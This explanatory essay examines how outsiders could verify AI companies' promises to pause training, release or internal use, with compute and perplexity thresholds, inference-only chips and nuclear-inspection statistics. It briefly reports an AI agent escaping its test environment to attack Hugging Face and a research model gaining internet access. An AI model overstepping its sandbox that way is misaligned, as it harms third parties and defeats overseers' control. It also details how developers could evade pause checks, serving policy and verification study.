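# Verifying that AI developers have refrained from training, releasing or internally using a model

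## Promises to refrain and why they are hard to confirm

A negative commitment is a promise not to do something. The main ones in artificial intelligence (AI) are promises not to train a model, not to release it, and not to use it inside the company that built it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced all three. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of building it) from November to January. It also put the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) on hold and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.

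Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the promises in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Each leaves Anthropic some discretion. The company will delay pretraining by at least six weeks, and for longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future systems more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that work on security, safety and alignment (getting a system to behave as its makers intend) is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that the company may lengthen the wait later. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90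 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own.

The hold on releases is the vaguest of these promises. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top lines, Mythos and Fable. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell which launches the hold stops. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

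The verifier is whoever has to confirm such a promise, which could be a rival deciding whether to slow down as well, a regulator, an international body or a hired evaluator. The inspected party is the company or state that made the promise. The verifier wants to know whether any evidence short of continuous access can show that something did not happen.

### Training a model and using it

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and a training run is one such computation from start to finish. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and images and gradually adjusts its billions of weights. This can take months and tens of thousands of specialized chips, according to Amodei in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. In reinforcement learning, which comes after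 pretraining, the model attempts tasks, human raters or a grading program score the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can already work as a model.

Inference is running a model to get outputs from it, without changing its weights. It happens when a customer asks a chatbot a question, and when a program inside the company sends the model a million coding problems overnight.

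General release makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. Internal use is use by the developer's own staff or systems, and it can go on for a long time without any release. In 2024 Anthropic failed to release a model it had promised, Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg reported that the timetable was slipping and that the big laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, claimed that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it performed well, kept it back, and used it to generate training data for a smaller model and to help score that model's outputs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes both accounts. SemiAnalysis's account is second-hand and may be wrong. But under either account, outsiders would see only that the model never shipped, and Anthropic now promises a 14-day delay before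 the kind of use that SemiAnalysis described.

### The objection that nobody can see the pause

In response to the November announcement, the blogger at techtrenches.dev asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause happened, and concluded that "there is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit." Outsiders never saw the November date in advance, and they will not be able to watch pretraining begin. Their only evidence of both the plan and the delay is what the company has written. The company is also the sole judge of whether its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead.

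Anthropic's claim of a delay has two parts, that it had planned to begin the run in November and that it did not begin before January. A dated planning document could confirm the plan if the verifier trusts the date. The blogger believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in a stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It is much harder to confirm that Anthropic did not begin before January. A schedule with nothing on it for December would not be enough, because the company could have begun the run that month and left it off the schedule.

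The promise is even harder to confirm because it has no fixed end. Anthropic can start once it is satisfied, so outsiders can't tell whether it started after a strict internal review or no review at all. Such promises also don't always last. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. A verifier therefore has to know which promise was in force on a given day.

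In the same essay, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which techtrenches.dev quotes to argue against the 14-day wait.

### Proving an act and proving an absence

The objection rests on the difficulty, in any field, of proving that an act did not take place. Doing so requires checking every place, time and form in which it could have occurred, whereas one good observation is enough to prove that it did.

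Anthropic's announcement contains both kinds of claim. Mathur reports that the company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. An auditor could check a sample of the repairs to confirm that the software changed, and talk to some of the employees who moved. Each confirmed repair counts toward the claim. Checks on the pretraining delay don't accumulate in the same way, because finding a data center idle on Tuesday doesn't rule out training there on Wednesday or at any other data center.

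In the language of logic, an accusation of breach is a "there exists" statement and a finding of compliance is a "for all" statement. Write A(p, t, f) for "the forbidden act occurred at place p, at time t, in form f". Then:

- Breach: there is at least one combination of p, t and f for which A(p, t, f) is true.
- Compliance: A(p, t, f) is false for every combination of p, t and f.

Suppose a company has 10 data centers, its promise lasts 14 days, the verifier checks hour by hour, and the prohibited act could take four forms. The verifier then has 10 × 336 × 4 = 13,440 combinations of data center, hour and form to check. Evidence of the act in any one of them proves a breach, but strictly proving that the company kept its promise requires ruling out all of them. If the company also has an eleventh data center that the verifier doesn't know about, another 1,344 combinations go unchecked.

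The arithmetic overstates the difficulty of verifying some promises, because acts differ in how many of these combinations they fill. A frontier pretraining run that lasts for months on tens of thousands of chips would fill a great many, so a verifier could miss most of them and still detect the run. An engineer who asks a new model for help with its successor's code may need only an afternoon and a small part of one machine. A general release can hardly be secret, since customers have to know about it, though a quiet handover to a few chosen users could be. Incomplete checking is therefore much more effective for a promise not to pretrain than for a promise not to use a model internally, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

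### OpenAI's pauses as outsiders saw them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back training several times in August and September 2026, after an incident in July in which an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a pause in reinforcement learning and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave that run's restart date. Astra was the company's next major model. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause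 over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models that it meant to deploy | Two weeks; no start date given | A company post on 18 August, when the pause was already over |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | Company posts of 18 August and 1 September |
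| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | From 7 August, with jobs resuming one by one; no overall end date given | Company statements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October (so from about 20 September) | A company statement on 23 October, 22 days after the restart |

Everything in the right-hand column comes from OpenAI, including the plan to delay Astra's release. A White House official confirmed that plan to Axios in August, but the official knew about it because OpenAI had told the administration.

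Nothing in the coverage suggests that OpenAI trained models when it said it had stopped. But a verifier could not have found out if it had, because there is no clear limit to where it would have to look, permitted work resembles forbidden work, and the developer being inspected controls the records. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

A verifier of the two-week pause would first have needed to know which two weeks to examine. Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun and got no reply, as it reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. News reports disagreed on whether the pause had already happened. AFP wrote in ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) that OpenAI had halted training for two weeks and then resumed, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model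 training, slows development pace amid safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had not revealed when it planned to begin. OpenAI's post described a pause in reinforcement learning, but Reuters called it a pause in "model testing", which is inference and does not change a model's weights. A verifier would also have needed to know where to look, and OpenAI's post does not list the computers on which the training would otherwise have run.

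Even a verifier who knew which two weeks to check and had a complete list of computers would have found those computers busy. OpenAI never promised to stop all computing, and smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the hold on its largest runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Someone monitoring only the chips or the electricity meter would have trouble telling a permitted evaluation from forbidden reinforcement learning, because in both the model works through tasks and a program scores the results. The difference is whether the weights change afterwards. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait even that difference disappears, because a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher may run the same model on the same machines in the same way, and only the purpose of the work determines whether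 the promise was kept.

The evidence that could show whether a developer kept its promise is in logs, schedules, checkpoints and the memories of staff, and the developer decides who sees it and when. For the 22 days after 1 October, twice as long as the pause itself, no one could have known from OpenAI's public statements that training was running again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, and that OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but that they said they had not verified the repairs.

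A developer that controls the records can also hide why it stopped training. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report on the August pause, describes online commenters who found OpenAI's security work close to a black box and wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Liu notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. The motive doesn't matter to a verifier who only has to establish that training stopped, but it probably matters to a rival deciding whether to match the pause, since a company whose run has failed gives up very little by halting it.

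Easing some of these difficulties makes others worse. If a company promises to do no training at all, the verifier need not distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, but must check every machine that could train anything, however small. If the company promises only to hold back one large run, as OpenAI did until 28 August, the verifier can ignore the small machines, but must make sure the company isn't passing off the forbidden run as permitted ones by renaming it or splitting it up.

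## Wording the promise so that a breach can be recognized

The wording of a company's promise largely determines whether the company can pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. The drafter has to specify which activity the promise covers, above what threshold, between which dates and with what exemptions, and who decides doubtful cases.

Anthropic's November promise covers pretraining but not all training. A company can refrain from pretraining and still make an existing model much more capable through reinforcement learning. To cover both stages, a drafter can forbid any computation that changes a model's weights. A verifier can check a computer log against that wording without knowing what the engineers called the job. The promise also has to bind subsidiaries and contractors and cover rented machines, or the company could hand the work to a partner without breaking it.

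Taken literally, a promise not to train models would rule out even a toy model on a laptop. The promise therefore needs a threshold, which can be an amount of computing, a level of capability or a date.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each of 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 10⁷ seconds (just under four months), the run would have taken 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁷ operations.

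A verifier would use purchase records, electricity use and logs to measure how many chips the developer has and how long they were busy. The verifier can often judge a training run before it begins, because the developer has to set aside the chips in advance.

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold because they can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If training efficiency doubles every *d* years, a run of *C* operations after *t* years achieves what *C* × 2^(*t*/*d*) operations would have achieved at the start. If it doubles every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁷ operations would allow a model that originally needed 8 × 10²⁷. To keep ruling out the same models, the cap has to fall on a schedule.

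A cap on each run also gives the company a reason to split its runs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favors caps on the compute that goes into AI research and development. Splitting runs would not help a company evade a cap on its total compute.

### Capability thresholds and Pachocki's proposal

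A capability threshold limits what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. His example of a sufficient advance, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

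Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages −ln *p* over a long text of *N* tokens:

- Log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss): L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]
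- Perplexity: e^L

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. The table combines figures from The Vanguard USA and from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

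| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further capabilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, not the ceiling Pachocki wants, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out. Do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that he gave neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect.

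To check a perplexity limit, a verifier would measure the model's perplexity on a fixed text. OpenAI's scores come from held-out parts of its own internal code, and scores on different texts aren't comparable. A common limit would therefore need a common text that no developer had trained on, probably held by a third party. The verifier would also have to confirm that it was testing the company's best model, because a company that had crossed the limit could submit an earlier checkpoint with a worse score. It would have to test during training too, since the score improves as a run proceeds and the developer can only forecast where it will end.

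A new pretraining method that reaches the same perplexity with half the chips would undermine a compute cap but not a perplexity limit. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. A perplexity limit is less useful for progress after pretraining. The Vanguard USA reports that Pachocki admits step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. He also concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks. The limit could also be set at the wrong score. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

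### Calendar thresholds

A calendar threshold forbids an activity until a given date. The verifier only has to establish when the work began, but the drafter has to define the event that starts the waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when it finishes training a model, so a company using that wording could keep a training run going at a low level while using a late checkpoint to help develop the next model. Counting 14 days from the saving of each checkpoint would prevent this.

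Algorithmic progress doesn't change the date on which a delay ends, but it reduces what the delay achieves, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland reports that in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it for every new model until then. A 60-to-90-day wait would push it back by about two months. These are medians of very wide distributions from one group's model, so the comparison between them is more useful than any single number.

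For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A rule about dates would then depend on a judgment about capability, and a company could argue that its latest model was only slightly better than the last.

### Why a delay needs a baseline

Even a verifier who could observe when a training run began would need to know when the company had planned to begin it. A company that had always meant to start in January could announce a six-week delay without changing its plans.

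A delay could be checked only if the company filed its plans before it had any reason to misstate them. The filing would state how many operations the next training run would use, which data centers and chips were set aside for it, and when it was planned to start and end. Chip rentals, power contracts and budget approvals from the same period would support the filing, because they cost money to fake. The company would also have to list the models it already had, with fingerprints of their checkpoints, because otherwise it could train a new model and claim that it already existed.

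None of this has to be public. The company can leave a sealed copy of the plan with an auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short string computed from the document with a standard formula. When the company reveals the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed, because changing even one word would produce a different string.

A hash shows that the plan is unaltered, but not that the company meant to follow it. A company that expects calls for a delay can file a start date earlier than it intends, then "postpone" to the date it had planned all along. Regular filings help because a verifier can compare each old plan with what the company did.

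A simpler solution is to promise not to start a run before a fixed date, instead of promising a delay. "No run above 10²⁵ operations before 15 January" needs no baseline, because starting any such run before that date is a breach. A rival would still need the filed plan to judge how much the company gave up.

### Exemptions and who rules on them

Anthropic's pause allows smaller-scale research to continue, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Suppose a verifier finds that Anthropic ran a training job on 2,000 chips in mid-December. Anthropic confirms the job but calls it a small experiment, while the verifier suspects it was the opening stage of the postponed run. More monitoring would not settle this, because they agree on the facts and disagree about how to classify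 the job.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August raised a similar difficulty. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on models "intended for deployment". Under that wording, a training run is forbidden only if the company intends to release the model, and the company can change its mind afterwards.

Limiting the size of exempt runs turns the dispute back into one about facts, provided that the operations in successive runs are added together. If the promise exempts every run below 1% of the threshold, a company can train the forbidden model in about 100 installments, each starting from the checkpoint saved by the previous one. The count for a model therefore has to include the operations used to train every earlier version it was built from. A limit on the total operations in all exempt runs would also stop the company from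 running thousands of separate experiments.

An exemption for safety work is harder to define, because an experiment that teaches researchers how to monitor a model may also teach them how to improve it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor a policy that depends on distinguishing safety work from riskier research. They would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. That would cost the economy less than a general halt, but somebody would have to decide which projects were risky. Requiring the company to register each exempt project before starting it would at least prevent it from labeling a run as exempt after a verifier had found it.

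The promise should also name who decides whether it has been broken. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments. The blogger thezvi asks who would audit them and who would judge whether they were good enough, and he doubts that anyone could specify a report that companies could not game. Amodei would also let the government block dangerous training through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports that power but expects disputed judgment calls under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A drafter can still set a deadline for rulings and say what happens until then. The company will want to raise doubtful cases early if work must stop while a case is open, but it will want a slow ruling if work may continue.

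### Promises with a condition, or with no threshold

Some promises take the form "if X happens, we will stop". A company breaks such a promise only if X happens and it carries on, so the verifier has to establish both. Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause training, which it rolled back in February 2026, depended on whether its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. There is no agreed way to measure either the capabilities or the control, and Anthropic made the comparison itself, so it could have trained without interruption and nobody could have shown that it had broken the pledge.

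A promise commits a company to very little if the company can withdraw it just as the promise's condition is met. A notice period, during which the old wording still binds the company, would give rivals and regulators time to respond.

In his November essay, Amodei makes another conditional promise. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief, which a verifier cannot inspect. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would discover he was wrong.

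A conditional promise is much easier to check if the company promises not to start until a named evaluator has signed a certificate that tests went well, rather than promising to stop if they go badly. The verifier then looks for the signed, dated certificate.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, contains two principles. One would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, but it gives no number for any threshold. The other calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The statement gives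 no unit for "smart relative to people" and no starting value, so no test result could count as a breach.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. For a verifier, he is right, at least for now. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter, and OpenAI considers perplexity the most promising basis for thresholds, so numerical limits may follow.

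### Replacing restraint with a visible act

The best way to word the promise is to require the company to do something visible that prevents the forbidden act. The verifier then only has to confirm that the company did it, rather than rule out every way the company might have broken the promise. This works best when the visible act fully prevents the forbidden one and would take a long time to undo.

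Reassigning staff does poorly on both counts. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from expanding models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance teams. But the engineers who remain can start a training run, and the others could return to their old work within a day.

Shutting down a data center prevents training only at that site, and only while it stays closed. Closing a chip factory affects every data center that would have bought its chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite imagery and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a factory has closed. If factories stay open, inspectors could check that they make only authorized designs. Neither closing nor inspecting factories affects the chips that customers already own.

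### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause," which would apply this approach to the whole industry. Three of them summarized the paper in Mint, and Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both co-authors, explained it to Nautilus.

Manufacturers would replace chips that can train frontier models with inference-only chips. To run a model, which is called inference, a chip passes data forward through the model's weights to get an output. Training also requires the chip to work backward from the error in that output, calculate how much each weight contributed, and write new weights. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. Its makers could also set it to run only models that had passed safety standards. In one design,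 they would build an approved model's weights into the circuits, where nobody can change them. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models replace old ones quickly, and a pause would remove that drawback.

The old chips would remain a danger for some time because factories could not replace them all at once. States would first have to find and register the vast majority of them and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as inference-only chips arrived. According to the paper, the pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

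They expect enforcement to work because so few firms can make the necessary equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. The size of a frontier training run also makes cheating harder to hide. They concede that training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect, but going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

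That protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, a run that needed 100,000 chips in 2026 would need about 100 in 2036. If it doubled every two years, the run would need about 3,100. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers often need large runs to show that a new method works, but the authors accept that cheating could still become easier to hide.

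Inference-only chips also might not work as intended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that users could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at training. A developer might also get around the restriction through reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at tasks are inference. The developer could run those attempts on permitted chips and update the weights on a small hidden stock of old chips. Chips with built-in weights would block this because they could not run the updated model.

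A pause would have considerable drawbacks. It would slow AI progress, as intended, but would also hold back science that depends on training. One proposal is to set up internationally governed "preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would be an exemption, so there would be the usual arguments over which work qualifies, but a few known sites are far easier to watch than a whole industry. Companies that already own frontier models would face no new competitors and could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

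Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The paper avoids part of that objection by considering only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has. Fithian says the tools for confirming this are still in development, and Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

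Even if inference-only chips worked perfectly, they could verify only a promise not to train a model. They would run an existing model for its developer's own staff as well as they would for customers, so they could not show that a company had refrained from releasing a model or using it internally.

### A vague pledge rewritten

Anthropic's promise about pretraining could become checkable without new hardware. The numbers below are only examples. On the assumptions used above for Astra, 100,000 chips would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁵ operations.

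| Part of the promise | As announced | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Pretraining | Any computation that changes a model's weights, on any machine that Anthropic owns, rents or borrows |
| Threshold | The next flagship model | More than 10²⁵ operations on any one model during the period, counting work on the versions it grew from |
| Period | From November to January, at least six weeks | From 00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 15 January 2027 at the earliest |
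| Exemptions | Smaller-scale research | Runs below the threshold that Anthropic registers before they start, up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations in total |
| Doubtful cases | Anthropic decides | A named outside evaluator rules within three days, and the work stops until then |
| End | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | When the evaluator certifies that Anthropic has passed tests listed in advance |

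The new version is stricter than the original because it also limits reinforcement learning on existing models. Restricting only pretraining would require defining where pretraining ends, which would revive the argument over labels. Under the wording in the right-hand column, a verifier who finds a December log entry for a single run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations can call it a breach without asking what the run was for.

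## How much checking supports a finding of absence

Finding no violation is evidence of absence only to the degree that the check would have found one. Suppose a company agrees to a checkable limit on training runs, and a verifier reads its December logs and finds no run above the limit. This is very weak evidence that the company complied that month if it could have deleted an entry, but fairly strong evidence if the chips generated the log and the company could not alter it.

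Detection probability is the chance that a given set of checks would reveal a breach if there were one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to confirm that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) bases detection probability on the chance of examining the right item and the chance of recognizing that something is wrong with it. A verifier with a 50% chance of visiting the right data center and a 40% chance of recognizing forbidden training there has a detection probability of 20%.

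Sampling cannot raise that figure to 100%. NAPPO, the North American plant-protection organization, notes in guidance on inspecting plant shipments that a clean sample shows only, with a stated level of confidence, that any infestation is below a stated level.

### Three formulas

Suppose each surprise visit to a company has a probability *p* of revealing a breach, so it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the visits are independent, meaning that a miss on one makes a miss on the next no more likely, then *k* visits all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

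- Detection probability after *k* visits = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each visit has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, five visits have a 67% chance of detecting it at least once, and ten have an 89% chance. Each extra visit adds less than the one before. These figures assume that there is something to find on every visit. A forbidden run that lasts one day is exposed only to inspection on that day, however many visits the verifier makes that month.

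Sampling works in a similar way. A verifier who picks *n* of a company's *N* racks (cabinets of chips) at random misses any particular rack with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the company is misusing *D* racks, the verifier has to miss all of them to find nothing:

- Detection probability of the sample ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*

If the verifier checks 100 of 1,000 racks and the company is misusing 20, the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the verifier has about an 88% chance of detecting the breach. The exact formula, which assumes no rack is checked twice, gives almost the same result. If the company is misusing only two racks, as it might when engineers use a forbidden model internally, the chance of detection falls to 19%.

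A rival wants to know how likely a breach still is after a clean check, which depends on how suspicious the rival was beforehand. Imagine 100 companies, of which 10 are cheating. A check with a 50% detection probability catches five of the cheats and clears the other 95 companies. Five of those 95 are cheating, so the chance that a cleared company is a cheat is about 5%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. If *r* is the suspicion before the check and *d* is the detection probability, then, ignoring false alarms:

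- Suspicion after a clean check = *r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)]

| Suspicion before | After a clean check with 50% detection | After a clean check with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

Two governments can accept the same inspection results and still disagree in good faith about whether the company cheated, because they suspected it to different degrees beforehand. A verifier does better to publish the probability that its inspections would have caught cheating, and let readers weigh that against their own suspicion.

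### Where the arithmetic fails

Checks often fail together. Ten independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a breach would together detect it 99.9% of the time. But if all ten rely on records from one monitoring program, and there is a 20% chance that the company has tampered with that program to hide the breach, their combined chance of detecting it is at most 80%. More checks of the same records can't raise that limit, so adding a different kind of check usually helps more than repeating the first. The IAEA glossary draws the same distinction for measurements. Repeating a measurement averages out random error but doesn't reduce systematic error, such as that from a scale that always reads too high.

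The company will also hide the breach where the checks are weakest. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, work through an invented but realistic uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders in three groups. The cheat needs roughly enough material for one bomb. The best plan they find is to empty almost all of one enriched cylinder, which supplies about 80% of the amount, and take the rest from depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of picking the emptied one. Combined with a 2.6% chance of noticing the rest, the detection probability is 11.2%. The IAEA calculates detection for many such patterns and reports the lowest figure.

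An AI company would have a similar choice. Suppose each rack holds 100 chips, each as fast as those in the Astra estimate. One rack could then perform about 3.6 × 10²³ operations in six weeks, so a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need 28 racks working full-time. A company with 1,000 racks could dedicate 28 of them to the run, and a sample of 100 racks would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Or the company could use just under 3% of every rack's time. Every rack in the sample would then have done forbidden work, but a check too crude to notice a 3% discrepancy would miss it. Nuclear inspectors prepare for both plans by combining many quick measurements with a few precise ones.

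More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 2% chance of raising an alarm at an innocent company, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Suppose the checks would raise at least one alarm in 90% of breaches, and the verifier initially thought a breach was 10% likely. An alarm would then raise that probability only to about 23%. The verifier could require a larger discrepancy before raising an alarm, but would then miss more breaches.

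The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of a statistical test at about 1%, and it treats an alarm as a reason to look again. If a seal is broken, for example, inspectors measure what is in the container, because a broken seal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed material.

### How nuclear inspectors decide

The IAEA chooses its sample sizes by working the sampling formula backward. It starts with the chance of missing a breach that it is willing to accept, β, and the smallest number of items that a cheat would have to tamper with, *D*:

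- Sample size: *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

The IAEA usually sets its low, medium and high detection probabilities at 20%, 50% and 90%. For the company with 1,000 racks and a forbidden run that needs 28, the formula gives samples of 8, 25 and 79 racks. The true detection probability may be lower, because an inspector can examine the right item and miss what is wrong. The IAEA has had numerical goals of this kind since 1977, when an advisory group proposed them. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

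Sampling declared cylinders can't reveal a plant that the state never declared. To find such a plant, the IAEA relies on a wider inquiry, which can end in what it calls the "broader conclusion". The state must first have two agreements in force. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the agency verify all the nuclear material that the state declares. An additional protocol, which the agency introduced after Iraq hid a weapons program from its inspectors, gives it access to more places and information about related research, manufacturing and exports.

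A group at the agency then compares everything it knows about the state, including the state's declarations, inspection results, trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. It works out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, and follows up on questions and inconsistencies. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of past nuclear work. AI verifiers lack this advantage, because deleting a checkpoint leaves no physical residue. Internal committees review the findings, and the agency reconsiders its conclusion every year.

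The IAEA (2025) reports finding "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities". From this and its checks on declared material, the agency concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This conclusion goes further than the finding, because a state could have a secret plant that left no indications. The agency's level of access and the thoroughness of its search justify the step. The agency attaches no probability to its conclusion.

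The agency often declines to take that step. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others it concluded only that *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. In a 2026 European Union statement, the number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75, and 63 were still under evaluation.

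Iran shows how the agency words a finding when it has lost access. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report on Iran issued the following June, the agency keeps what it measured apart from what it estimated and what it does not know:

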